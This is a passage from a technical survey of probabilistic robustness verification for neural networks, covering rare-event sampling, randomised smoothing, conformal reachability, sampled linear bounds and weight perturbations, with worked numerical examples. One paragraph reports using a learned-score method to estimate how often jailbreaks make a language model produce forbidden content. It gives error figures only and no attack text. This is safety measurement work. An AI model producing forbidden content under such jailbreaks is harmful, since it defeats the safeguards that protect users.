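After the first level, the 10,000 samples start as copies of only 1,000 survivors. If the random steps are too few or too small, the copies stay close to the originals, and the usual error formula overstates the estimate's precision. The estimate can also be biased. Running the procedure several times reveals the random scatter, but not a bias that all the runs share.

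Missed failure regions are more dangerous because the result can look precise. Suppose the output of the example network must also stay below 2. At (1, 0.5), the output reaches this limit when the second reading rises by about 0.5, and the total failure probability becomes 4.5 × 10^−7. An importance sampler centred on x2 = 0 would almost never draw a reading that high. It would still return 2.9 × 10^−7 with a small calculated error, missing more than a third of the failures.

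Methods that approximate the edge of the failure region near a single point have the same weakness. According to *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026), the approximation may describe the region incompletely.

Splitting can go wrong when the samples with the lowest scores do not lead toward failure. For example, a network's output might drop quickly to 0.1 as one input rises and then stay flat, while a second input lowers the output slowly but all the way to 0. The early levels would keep mostly samples with a high first input and might discard every sample on the path to failure.

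Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026), in *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, found that existing methods broke down on several test functions with separate failure regions. Their remedy uses techniques from evolutionary algorithms for maintaining several separate groups of solutions at once. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) prioritizes coverage when choosing the initial q, then refines it. A simpler precaution is to run gradient-guided searches from many starting points before sampling. If these searches end in places the sampler never visited, the estimate is too low.

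### The first experiments with splitting

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal methods had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found a counterexample for each of the 172 and reported a probability of zero for the other 328. Plain Monte Carlo with 10 billion samples missed eight of the rarest violations. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain Monte Carlo.

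Keeping a quarter or half of the samples at each level introduced some bias, but more random steps reduced it. When a tenth of the samples were kept, it made little difference whether each sample took 100 steps or 1,000.

The next tests used image classifiers and noise spread uniformly over a box. For networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, splitting took a few minutes per estimate, while plain Monte Carlo with 5 billion samples took about twenty minutes. Splitting needed at least 250 steps per level for acceptable accuracy on handwritten digits, and more on colour pictures, which have about four times as many inputs. For a classifier with about 2 million parameters, memory limited each level to 300 samples. The splitting estimates agreed with plain Monte Carlo wherever it found enough violations to compare, but the estimates for the rarest failures could not be checked this way.

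In a last experiment, Webb and colleagues followed a digit classifier through training meant to make it provably robust to disturbances of 0.1. They measured its robustness on 50 test images to disturbances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The network already withstood 0.1 on most images before this training began. Robustness at 0.2 improved, but at 0.3 it began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data. The researchers could not have detected these changes with the training method's certificates, because computing them at 0.2 or 0.3 exhausted the GPU's memory.

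### SCARCE and learned scores

Some failures have no natural score, so *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-made score with a learned one. A second network turns each input into a short vector, and a formula measures how close that vector is to the vectors of known failures. Splitting then uses this closeness to set its levels.

They tested the method on images of handwritten digits under random disturbances. The reference values came from one million plain samples per image. They chose five formulas using 50 images and evaluated them on 100 others, where the average failure probability was 0.403%. The five formulas gave average estimates between 0.402% and 0.403%. A conventional splitting method gave 0.96%, and its average error per image was roughly 400 to 500 times as large as those of the five formulas.

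That factor overstates the improvement. Much of the gap comes from a badly chosen threshold in the conventional method, which produced false positives on 70 of the 100 images. The failures were also common enough, at 0.4%, for plain Monte Carlo to reach a 10% relative error with about 25,000 samples. Building the learned score also requires examples of failures, which a team that has never seen its network fail doesn't have. A score trained on one kind of failure may not help find another.

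With 95% confidence, the SCARCE estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. This guarantee limits overestimation, but a safety argument requires assurance that the true probability is not much higher than the estimate.

Wang, Dong and colleagues also applied the method to jailbreaks, in which a user gets a language model to produce forbidden content. Their estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. When they used the old calibration on a different style of attack, the error was about 42%. Recalibrating on the new attacks reduced it to 2.9%.

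### Average error and corruption benchmarks

Some robustness measures use random noise without estimating a failure probability. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, add normal noise to all the test inputs, compute the network's mean squared error and repeat this many times. Their measure is the 95th percentile of these errors. They test five data sets, scaling the noise to the standard deviation of each input, and fit an S-shaped curve to the growth of the error. From the curves they derive an index of relative robustness, where 1 is best.

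| Data set | Noise at which the error limit doubles | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | above 1 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The network whose error doubles at the smallest noise ranks first on the index, because the index rescales all the curves to the same height and compares only their shapes. The rescaling removes the difference between the fitted curve for cancer deaths, which rises towards about 240 times the original error, and the one for heart disease, which rises towards about twice the original error. The noise level at which the error doubles is more useful, but it is still based on the average error, which barely changes if one reading in a million goes badly wrong.

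Corruption benchmarks apply a fixed list of realistic disturbances to a standard test set. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five strengths. Its main score is the network's error rate on each kind of corruption divided by an older reference network's error rate on the same kind, averaged over all 15.

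This makes networks easy to compare, but the score gives every corruption the same weight, however often it occurs in operation. Suppose a classifier is wrong 2% of the time in clear weather and 60% of the time in dense fog. Equal weights give an error rate of 31%. If dense fog occurs 1% of the time and the weather is otherwise clear, the error rate in operation is 2.6%. An operator who knows these frequencies can reweight the results, but the benchmark does not supply them.

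### Dependence on the assumed distribution

If the standard deviation in the example is 0.12 instead of 0.1, the failure probability at (1, 0.5) rises by a factor of about 54, to 1.5 × 10^−5. At ten readings a second, violations then occur about every 1.8 hours instead of every four days. Ordinary uncertainty can be this large. If the figure of 0.1 comes from 51 calibration readings, the 95% upper limit on the true standard deviation is 0.12. Drawing more samples from the assumed distribution would not correct the error.

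The shape of the distribution matters even more. If the analyst knows only that the errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that the second reading drops by 0.5 or more can be as high as 3.8%. If the distribution is also symmetric with a single peak, the limit is still 0.9%. The reduction from 0.9% to 2.9 × 10^−7 comes almost entirely from assuming that the errors follow a normal curve even five standard deviations out, where nobody has enough measurements to check. Rare faults also add to the probability of failure. If the second sensor drops to zero once in a million readings, that fault adds more than three times as much as the normally distributed noise.

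Persistent errors make samples harder to count. Under the data-sheet limits used earlier, bias and drift together can shift a sensor's reading by up to 0.18, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.03. At the reading (1, 0.25), a device without bias or drift practically never fails, while the worst device fails on about 1% of its readings until someone recalibrates it. Three million readings from one good device therefore count as a single observation of the bias, and applying the zero-failure rule to them does not bound the failure rate of other devices.

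### Searching for the worst distribution

If the distribution is unknown, robustness can be defined over a set of plausible distributions. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the distributions in the set. This value lies between the worst case and the result for any single distribution in the set. It equals the worst case if the set includes distributions that put all their weight on one disturbance.

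In practice, they search among mixtures of a few normal distributions. A small network sets the means, widths and proportions, and training adjusts them to cause as many errors as possible. The method generates the noise at low resolution and enlarges it to the size of the image, so it favours smooth disturbances. For a standard image classifier called ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with up to 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, the shares of correctly classified images that stayed correct were:

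| Disturbance | Still correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Normal noise | 95.3% |
| Learned distribution | 76.3% |
| Gradient-guided attack, 3 steps | 3.1% |
| Stronger set of attacks | 0.0% |

The learned distribution is clearly more pessimistic than uniform or normal noise, but it isn't a guaranteed lower limit, because the search can miss worse distributions and did so here. Letting the noise depend on the image cannot raise the true minimum, since the same noise can still be used for every image. Yet the search found 73.3% with noise that did not depend on the image and 84.2% with noise that could. The lowest value, 64.9%, came from noise that depended only on the image's class. All these figures are therefore upper limits on the quantity that Wang, Zhang and colleagues define.

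For a few physical sensors, limits like the 3.8% above are safer because they hold for every distribution that meets the stated conditions. They are often too pessimistic to be useful, and improving them requires evidence about the tails of the sensors' errors.

### Claims about the whole domain

Mu and Lim try to extend the statistical guarantee from single inputs to the whole domain. Their measure, Tower robustness, is the probability that the network is correct when both the input and its disturbance are random. For each test image, they run an exact binomial test of whether at most a share κ of the disturbances causes an error, accepting a risk α of wrongly passing the image. If a share P of the images passes, their lower limit on Tower robustness is

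(1 − κ)·(P − α)/(1 + α)

With κ and α both at 0.1, the limit cannot exceed 74%, even if every image passes, partly because the derivation has a sign error. The last factor should be (P − α)/(1 − α), which raises the maximum to 90%. The printed limit is still valid but lower than necessary.

The evaluation covered six training methods on the 10,000 test images of each of two data sets. On CIFAR-10, with disturbances of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, the best network reached a lower limit of just over 90.6%, which requires κ and α to be smaller than 0.1. The second-best network reached slightly above 80%. Formal proofs fit into the same measure because an image with a proof has no failing disturbances. An analyst can therefore use sampling only for the images that lack a proof.

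The guarantee assumes that disturbances are uniform within the box and that the test images are representative of those in operation. It also omits the confidence bound needed for the share of test images that pass. If none of 10,000 independent images fails, the zero-failure rule gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on the share of images that fail. Testing each image with a million disturbances instead of a thousand does not lower this limit. Supporting a domain-wide claim of less than one failure in a million by sampling alone requires about 3 million independently collected inputs, each with its own random disturbance, and no violations.

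## Guarantees that rest partly on sampling

Plain sampling estimates how often a network fails, but it cannot rule out failure for any particular disturbance. Some methods combine samples with a proof to support a stronger claim. Randomised smoothing proves that a decision cannot change within a certain radius of an input. Conformal reachability builds a set that contains a stated share of the outputs. PT-LiRPA inserts limits estimated from samples into the linear bounds of a verification program. All three have a small chance of being wrong. A fourth method avoids sampling and bounds the output distribution with certainty.

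### The smoothed vote and its radius

To classify a reading, randomised smoothing runs the network on many copies of it, each with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ added to every input, and returns the most frequent class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the method in its present form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

Let p be the probability that the network assigns a noisy copy to the leading class. If p is above one half, no disturbance with an L2 norm below

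R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the vote. Here Φ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The proof considers the worst region the leading class could occupy. A disturbance δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. This makes points ahead of the centre, in the direction of δ, more likely and points behind it less likely, and the ratio depends only on the position along δ. Among all regions with probability p, the one that loses most is therefore the one furthest behind, which has a flat edge perpendicular to δ. That edge is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) ahead of the centre before the move and σ·Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ ahead afterwards. The leading class therefore keeps a probability of at least

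Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is below R. Nothing in the argument depends on how the network works, so it applies to networks of any size. This two-class form assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival.

In the example network, an input counts as "acceptable" if y is above 0 and as an "alarm" otherwise. At (1, 0.5) with σ = 0.25, a noisy copy raises an alarm almost only when the second reading drops by at least two standard deviations, so p is 0.977 and R is 0.25 · 2 = 0.5. This equals the network's true L2 radius because the boundary x2 = 0 is straight, like the boundary of the worst-case region in the proof. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) uses a different formula, which gives a radius of only 0.39 here.

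In practice the analyst has to estimate p from a finite number of copies, and uses the exact binomial lower bound in its place. If the votes split as expected, the example gives these radii with 95% confidence:

| Noisy copies | Acceptable | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 0.938 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 977 | 0.968 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 9,772 | 0.975 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 97,725 | 0.976 | 0.496 |

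The corners of the box in the example requirement are 0.42 away, so a hundred copies are too few to cover them, but a thousand are enough.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. With 100,000 noisy copies, the radius is about 4σ, and a radius of 8σ would take about 5 quadrillion copies. Increasing σ raises this limit, but the added noise obscures more of the input.

### Whose guarantee it is, and what it costs

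The certificate covers only the vote, so an engineer who certifies the vote but deploys the original network has no guarantee. Suppose the example network had a defect that made y negative for all readings within 0.01 of (1, 0.4). Only about 7 in 10,000 noisy copies would land there, so the certified radius would fall only from 0.5 to 0.497. Yet the original network would fail at a distance of 0.1.

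Sampling takes a lot of computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), Cohen and colleagues used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image on ImageNet, which amounts to more than 1,500 GPU-hours for 50,000 images, or nearly two minutes each. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote and calibrates its predictions once, so later images need far fewer runs.

Smoothing also reduces accuracy, partly because ordinary networks handle the added noise badly. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) compares earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10 using the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. At a radius of 0.5, networks trained without noise had a certified accuracy of 10 to 13%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Training with noise raised it to between 56 and 70%. The vote can also be wrong where the network is correct, near a corner of a class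 region. At (0, 0.05) the example network returns an acceptable 0.05, but only about 44% of the noisy copies give acceptable outputs, so the vote raises an alarm.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy of 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5 and 37% at a radius of 1. LipNeXt, the classifier with a small built-in Lipschitz constant, reached 22.4% at a radius of 1 in 2026. But LipNeXt runs only once per image, and its certificate has no sampling error.

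The Laplace-bridged method reportedly achieves higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and certifies nearly ten times faster. It calculates the effect of the noise using a local linear approximation of the network, so an assessor should ask how the certificate accounts for the approximation error. On CIFAR-10, its best variant scored 86.1% at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 81.0% at a radius of 3, where the best earlier method in the comparison scored 29.2%. A drop of only 5.1 points over a sixfold increase in radius is also a good reason to test these certificates with attacks.

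The guarantee is weak when every input can change at once. The largest box that fits in an L2 ball of radius R lets each of the n inputs change by at most R/√n. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, a radius of 0.5 therefore certifies against a change of only about a third of one brightness level in every value. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) has the same problem with far fewer inputs. Its radius of 0.05 covers changes of 0.010 to 0.013 per feature, and covering 0.05 per feature would take a radius of 0.19 to 0.26. The method keeps n small by certifying changes only within a chosen group of features, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who can change any other feature.

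### Conformal reachability

Conformal reachability works with the original network and describes its outputs. The analyst chooses a reading, a distribution of disturbances and a share ε of outputs that the set may miss, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw m disturbed readings, run the network on each and compute a score, such as the distance of the output from its nominal value.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
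3. Take the score with rank ℓ = (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. Form the set of all outputs whose score does not exceed the threshold.

This works because a new score is equally likely to fall into any of the m + 1 gaps between and around the sorted scores. It therefore stays within the threshold with probability at least 1 − ε.

In the example, let each sensor error be uniform up to 0.3 and let the score be the amount by which y falls below 1. With m = 999 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th smallest score, typically about 0.588, so the set contains all outputs of at least 0.412. The true minimum is 0.4, and the outputs between 0.4 and 0.412 that the set leaves out are about 1% of the total.

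The 99% is an average over all the calibration samples the analyst might have drawn. The chance that this particular sample gives a threshold covering more than 99% of the outputs is only about 54%. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, therefore state the share covered and the confidence in it separately. The confidence is calculated from a beta distribution and rises with the rank of the score used as the threshold. In the example, using the 997th score instead of the 990th raises the confidence to 99.7%.

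### Segmentation networks and NNV3

Hashemi and colleagues apply this to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, for example to mark the lungs in an X-ray. If each pixel is certified separately, the chances of error add up, so keeping the total at 0.1% for a 512 by 512 image would limit each pixel to about 4 in a billion. A conformal set for the whole output needs only one calibration. A pixel counts as robust if its original class scores higher than every other class throughout the set.

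The simplest set is a box around the sampled outputs, but it becomes very loose when the network has many outputs. In a NeurIPS 2025 paper, the group therefore trained a small ReLU network as a surrogate for the large one. They computed the surrogate's reachable set with a sound method, then enlarged it by a conformal bound on the difference between the two networks. These differences are usually much smaller than the outputs, so the enlargement is small.

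For the example network, 2·x2 is a good surrogate. With errors of up to 0.3, the surrogate's outputs range from 0.4 to 1.6. It differs from the network only where x1 is below x2, which happens for 1.4% of the disturbed readings, and the 99% threshold for the difference is 0.015. Enlarging the surrogate's output range by this threshold on each side gives 0.385 to 1.615. This set contains every possible output of the network, although the method guarantees only 99% coverage.

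A poor surrogate makes the set loose, and one with many inputs is hard to train and analyse. In their later paper, Hashemi and colleagues used the same models and data sets but disturbed more pixels, in some cases the whole image, and the surrogate method ran out of time or memory. They replaced the surrogate with a "clipping block", which encloses sampled outputs in a convex region and clips the network's output to it. The clipping block needs no training and works with any of the usual norms. They tested it on street scenes, retinal scans and lung X-rays, and report much less conservative results than earlier methods gave.

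The verification program NNV now offers the surrogate method alongside its sound analysis. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tested the method on TinyYOLO, a network that locates objects in images. They randomly chose three of the 72 properties in a competition benchmark, with disturbances of one brightness level per pixel. The method returned "unsat" for all three, taking 111 to 132 seconds each on a GPU. They used 9,230 calibration samples for each property, the number the formula requires for 99.9% coverage with 99.9% confidence when the second-largest score sets the threshold.

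An "unsat" result is weaker here than in a sound analysis, because the set may omit the outputs of some disturbed images. Tumlin and colleagues acknowledge this limit and present the three runs as a demonstration of feasibility. The limit matters most where someone may choose the disturbance deliberately, because a conformal set can leave out a counterexample that random noise almost never produces without lowering its coverage.

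### When deployment differs from calibration

The calibration argument requires new disturbances to come from the same distribution as the old ones. Suppose the second sensor of the example network drifts down by 0.12 after the analyst calculates the limit of 0.412. Its readings now range from 0.08 to 0.68, and 21% of the outputs, instead of 1%, fall below the limit.

Coverage can fall by at most the share of probability that has moved. In the example, 20% of the distribution has shifted to readings that were impossible before, and coverage falls by exactly 20 points. If engineers can bound the drift, they can subtract that bound from the stated coverage or include the drift in the calibration. They can also recalibrate periodically, but a sudden fault will still cause misses until the next calibration.

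As with plain sampling, a persistent bias needs separate treatment, because the 99% guarantee can hold on average over many devices while the outputs of one badly biased device fall outside the set at almost every reading. Each new nominal reading also needs a new calibration, because the set describes only the outputs around one reading.

### Sampled limits inside linear bounds

Linear bounds depend on the lowest and highest input each neuron can receive, and in deep networks the proven limits on these inputs are often far too wide. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-Based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) replaces the proven limits with sampled ones. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random points of the perturbation set, records each neuron's lowest and highest input, and computes the linear bounds from these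 values.

They illustrate it on a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Exact range | −33.0 | 18.9 |
| Interval propagation | −56 | 32 |
| CROWN | −42.0 | 24.3 |
| CROWN with limits from 10,000 samples | −34.4 | 24.2 |
| The same, with an allowance for error | −34.9 | 24.3 |

Sampling adds almost nothing for the example network, because interval arithmetic already gives exact limits in the first hidden layer. For errors of up to 0.45, 10,000 samples would typically raise the lower bound from −0.1 to about −0.094, which is still too low to guarantee anything.

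Sampled limits are never wider than the true ones and are usually too narrow. When they add no allowance for this, Marzari and colleagues claim only that the bounds hold for a stated share of the perturbation set. For one neuron, their formula gives 299 samples to cover 99% of the set with 95% confidence. That is correct for a single limit, but covering both a neuron's lower and upper limits takes 473 samples.

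The allowance is meant to extend the guarantee to the whole set. It estimates how far the true minimum lies below the smallest sample, using the gap between the two smallest samples and a tail exponent a. This exponent describes how quickly values become rare near the minimum. The allowance is

(gap between the two smallest values) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1)

where p is the accepted chance of error. The exponent in this formula appears to be inverted, since a short calculation with the limiting distribution gives 1/a in place of a. For the input x1 − x2 of the example's second neuron, a is 2, and an allowance meant to hold with 99% confidence would hold with only 96%. For a first-layer neuron that depends on ten inputs, the confidence would be about 37%.

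Branch and bound weakens the claim further because the program draws new samples for every subproblem. Each draw adds a chance of error, but the stated confidence accounts for the error in only one set of limits.

The practical results are better than these flaws suggest. For one digit classifier, Marzari and colleagues compared the bounds on all ten outputs with the exact ranges. Every bound was valid and tighter than that of α-CROWN. They also measured the largest disturbance that each method could certify, averaged over ten images per network:

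| Network | CROWN | Smoothing | CROWN with PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.0357 | 0.0461 | 0.0558 |
| Digits, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.0311 | 0.0345 | 0.0665 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0024 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

Smoothing certified the larger disturbance on the last network, though its certificate applies to the vote.

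On older competition benchmarks, adding PT-LiRPA to α,β-CROWN classified as robust all eight image queries that the original program had left open. On the harder of the two image benchmarks, total time fell from 1,430 to 426 seconds. On the two benchmarks with small networks, the original program had already settled every query. Marzari and colleagues write that the method lowers confidence by 0.01%, but their tables give a confidence of at least 99%, so the reduction is up to 1%. Since no exact method had settled the eight queries, nobody knows whether the answers are right. Such results are useful for deciding where a longer verification run is worthwhile, but a report should not present them as proofs.

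### Bounds on the output distribution without sampling

If the input distribution is known, the output distribution can also be bounded by calculation. In *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a ReLU network is affine on each of finitely many regions. To find the probability that the output y is at most t, they integrate the input density over the part of each region where y ≤ t. The result is exact if the density is piecewise polynomial.

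For the example network at (1, 0.5), if each sensor error is uniform between −0.6 and 0.6, the possible readings fill a square with an area of 1.44. The part of the square where y ≤ 1 has two pieces, one with x1 ≥ x2 and an area of 0.715, and another with x1 < x2 and an area of 0.01. The probability that y ≤ 1 is therefore 0.725/1.44, or 0.503.

For other densities, the method bounds the true curve above and below with simple pieces. Suppose the second sensor's error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.125, cut off at five standard deviations, and the requirement fails when the reading drops by four standard deviations or more. A single step above and below the curve bounds the failure probability between 0.15 and 13 in 100,000. Ten steps narrow this to between 2.5 and 3.8 in 100,000, and the true value is 3.1. For smooth activation functions, the method also bounds the network between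 two ReLU networks, which can be made as close as desired.

Kofnov and colleagues tested the method on small networks with one to three random inputs. For a network that predicts the progression of diabetes, the average gap between the upper and lower bounds was 0.013. Plain Monte Carlo estimates from 100 million samples fell outside the bounds at 7 of 20 points on average. This happens mainly where the distribution function is nearly flat and the bounds are extremely tight. The standard error with 100 million samples is at most 0.00005, so sampling is usually more precise than the bounds, but only the bounds are certain.

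A gap of 0.013 is also much too wide to support a claim of one failure in a million, unless the bounds are far tighter at the relevant point. The number of regions can grow as fast as the layer width raised to the power of the number of inputs times the number of layers, which restricts the method to problems with few random inputs.

### Comparison

| Method | Claim | Assumption | Cost | Typical failure |
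|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | The vote cannot change within an L2 radius, with stated confidence | The deployed system uses the vote | Up to 100,000 runs per certificate | Someone deploys the bare network, or all inputs change at once |
| Conformal reachability | The set contains a stated share of outputs, with stated confidence | Disturbances follow the calibration distribution | 9,230 runs for 99.9% coverage and confidence, plus any surrogate | Sensors drift, or an attacker finds a rare counterexample |
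| PT-LiRPA with allowance | The linear bounds hold for the whole perturbation set, with stated confidence | Sampled limits plus allowance contain the true limits | 350,000 runs per set of limits in the main tests | Limits are too narrow and the confidence is overstated |
| Distribution bounds | The probability of an output below a limit lies between two values, with certainty | The input density is known and its range is bounded | Integration over every region, shown for up to three random inputs | The density is wrong, or the gap is too wide for rare failures |

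## Varying the network's own parameters

The methods so far assume that the device uses exactly the weights the analyst examined. Rounding, memory faults and manufacturing variation all change the weights, and each needs its own perturbation set.

| Cause | Weights that change | What the analyst knows |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to fewer bits | All, each by at most half a rounding step | The exact values, once the rounded file exists |
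| Memory fault | One or a few, possibly by a large amount | The values a flipped bit can produce |
| Manufacturing spread in analog hardware | All, often together | A distribution, because every device differs |

Rounding to fewer bits is called quantisation. In the scheme used by Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Q-bit storage replaces each weight w with an integer number of steps:

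q = w/Δ, rounded to the nearest integer

Δ = (largest absolute weight or bias in the layer) / (2^(Q−1) − 1)

The device multiplies q by Δ before it computes. VeriVITAL's *Weight Perturbation Verification (ModelStar)*, in the documentation for the verification program NNV, puts the largest 8-bit error at about 0.195%, and each bit removed doubles it. Rounding to 8 bits doesn't change the example network's weights of 1 and −1, because they equal exactly 127 and −127 steps of 1/127.

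Once engineers have rounded the weights, they know the new values and can run an ordinary verification program on the rounded network. They need an analysis that treats the weights as uncertain only if they have not yet decided how to round, or if the weight errors differ from device to device.

### First-order sensitivity to a weight

A neuron i adds up its incoming signals, z_i = Σ w_ij·a_j + b_i. If the weight w_ij changes by a small amount δ, then z_i changes by δ·a_j, so

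∂y/∂w_ij = a_j · ∂y/∂z_i

The backward pass that gives the input slopes already computes ∂y/∂z_i for every neuron. One pass therefore gives the sensitivities to all the weights as well, however many there are. For the example network at (1, 0.5):

| Weight | Value | ∂y/∂w |
|---|---|---|
| x1 to first neuron | 1 | 1 |
| x2 to first neuron | 1 | 0.5 |
| x1 to second neuron | 1 | −1 |
| x2 to second neuron | −1 | −0.5 |
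| First neuron to output | 1 | 1.5 |
| Second neuron to output | −1 | 0.5 |

The slope of y with respect to x1 is 0 at this reading, but y is twice as sensitive to the two weights on x1 as to the two on x2. The input x1 reaches the output along two paths that cancel only while the weights match. We therefore can't tell from a ranking of sensors which weights need protection.

The absolute slopes add up to 5. If every weight can be off by d in the worst direction, y falls by about 5d. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation s, y has a standard deviation of √5·s, or about 2.2s. At the reading (1, 0.2), y is only 0.4, and with s = 0.05 the first-order estimate for that reading puts y below 0 on about one device in 23,000. Such a device fails at that reading every time, so a tester has to sample devices as well as readings.

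Errors in the weights can be harmless when they are correlated. If a temperature change multiplies all six weights by the same factor, 1 + s, the output is multiplied by (1 + s)², so its sign does not change.

### Weights as intervals

First-order slopes are only estimates, but intervals give a guarantee. Let every weight of the example network lie within d of its trained value, and keep the reading at (1, 0.5). The worst case makes the first neuron's contribution as small as possible and the second's as large as possible:

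- h1 is at least 1.5·(1 − d)
- h2 is at most (1 + d)·1 − (1 − d)·0.5 = 0.5 + 1.5d
- y is at least (1 − d)·1.5·(1 − d) − (1 + d)·(0.5 + 1.5d) = 1 − 5d

The terms in d² cancel, so the first-order estimate is exact here. The requirement holds for d below 0.2. If the three biases can also be off by d, the minimum is 1 − 8d.

Interval arithmetic gives the true minimum here because each weight appears only once in the formula. In a deeper network, early-layer weights appear repeatedly, so the bound becomes loose.

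In *Star based Reachability Analysis of Interval Neural Networks*, Bondalakunta and Prabhakar study networks whose weights and biases are all intervals. They extend star sets to enclose the outputs, and report better results than the existing method.

### Weight errors and input errors together

Now let each sensor err by up to e as well. With the worst weights, the output is 2(1 − d)·x2 − 4d·x1 wherever the second neuron is active. It is lowest when x2 is as low as possible and x1 as high as possible:

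y ≥ 2(1 − d)(0.5 − e) − 4d(1 + e) = 1 − 5d − 2e − 2de

The robustness radius is 0.5 without weight errors. A weight tolerance of 5% makes the bound 0.75 − 2.1e and reduces the radius to about 0.357.

Separate analyses of weight errors and sensor errors miss failures that the two cause together. With a weight tolerance of 5% and exact sensors, y stays at or above 0.75. With exact weights and sensor errors of up to 0.4, it stays at or above 0.2. Both checks pass, but the combined errors can lower y to −0.09. This happens for the reading (1.4, 0.1) on a device with hidden weights 0.95, 0.95, 1.05 and −0.95 and output weights 0.95 and −1.05.

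Adding the two separate losses, 0.25 and 0.8, isn't enough either, because it gives a minimum of −0.05 and leaves out a further loss of 0.04. That loss is the term 2de, which appears because a weight error has more effect when the reading it multiplies is also wrong.

For the example requirement, with e = 0.3, the minimum is 0.4 − 5.6d, so the weights may be off by up to about 7.1%. For weights of this size, a 4-bit format has a step of 1/7 and so an error of up to 1/14, also about 7.1%. An engineer who knows only the bit width therefore cannot quite prove the requirement for 4 bits, but can for 5.

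A simpler bound avoids searching for the worst weights. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* bounds the change in output by multiplying each parameter's error by its greatest possible influence anywhere in the input box, then summing over all parameters. For the example requirement, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of 7.4d + 4.2d² on the drop. This proves the requirement for weight errors of up to 5.2%, while the exact limit is 7.1%. The bound holds for any combination of active neurons, so the analyst does not have to check whether weight errors switch a neuron on or off.

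### Why uncertain weights are harder

When only the inputs vary, every uncertain signal is multiplied by a known number, so the output is a linear function of the inputs for any fixed set of active ReLUs. When the weights vary too, uncertain weights multiply uncertain signals. If weights in several layers are uncertain, the formula for the output contains products of two or more unknowns.

Linear programming cannot handle such products exactly, even without any ReLUs. Suppose a signal of 1 passes through two weights in a row, so that the output is w1·w2, and the output must stay below 0.9. The settings (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) are safe because both give 0.75, but their average, (1, 1), is unsafe because it gives 1. Linear programming relies on the average of two safe points always being safe, which is true when the formula is linear.

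A program can enclose the product of a weight and its input between flat surfaces, as the triangle relaxation does for a ReLU. But each enclosure adds slack, and a layer with 65,536 weights contains many such products.

### ModelStar

*ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes NNV's method for uncertain weights. The analyst fixes one input and lets the weights of a single layer vary. The signals entering that layer are then known, so its output is linear in the weight errors and a star set represents it exactly.

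The star set has one variable for each independent error. A "perturbation map" lists the weights that error changes and by how much, so one variable can describe a fault that affects several weights. If every weight in a fully connected layer has its own error, one variable per neuron is enough, without loss, because each weight feeds only one neuron. For the example's hidden layer at (1, 0.5), the four weight errors become two ranges, 1.5 ± 1.5d for the first neuron's input and 0.5 ± 1.5d for the second's.

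In a convolutional layer, the same weight feeds many neurons, so changing it changes their values together. Reducing the number of variables discards this information. Zubair and colleagues tested a network with five convolutional layers. In the first two, where they kept every variable, they proved all 20 test images robust to weight errors of 0.5% and 0.2% of the layer's weight range, the difference between its largest and smallest weight. In the other three, where they reduced the variables, the corresponding limits were only about 0.03 to 0.05%. They attribute most of this drop to the reduction.

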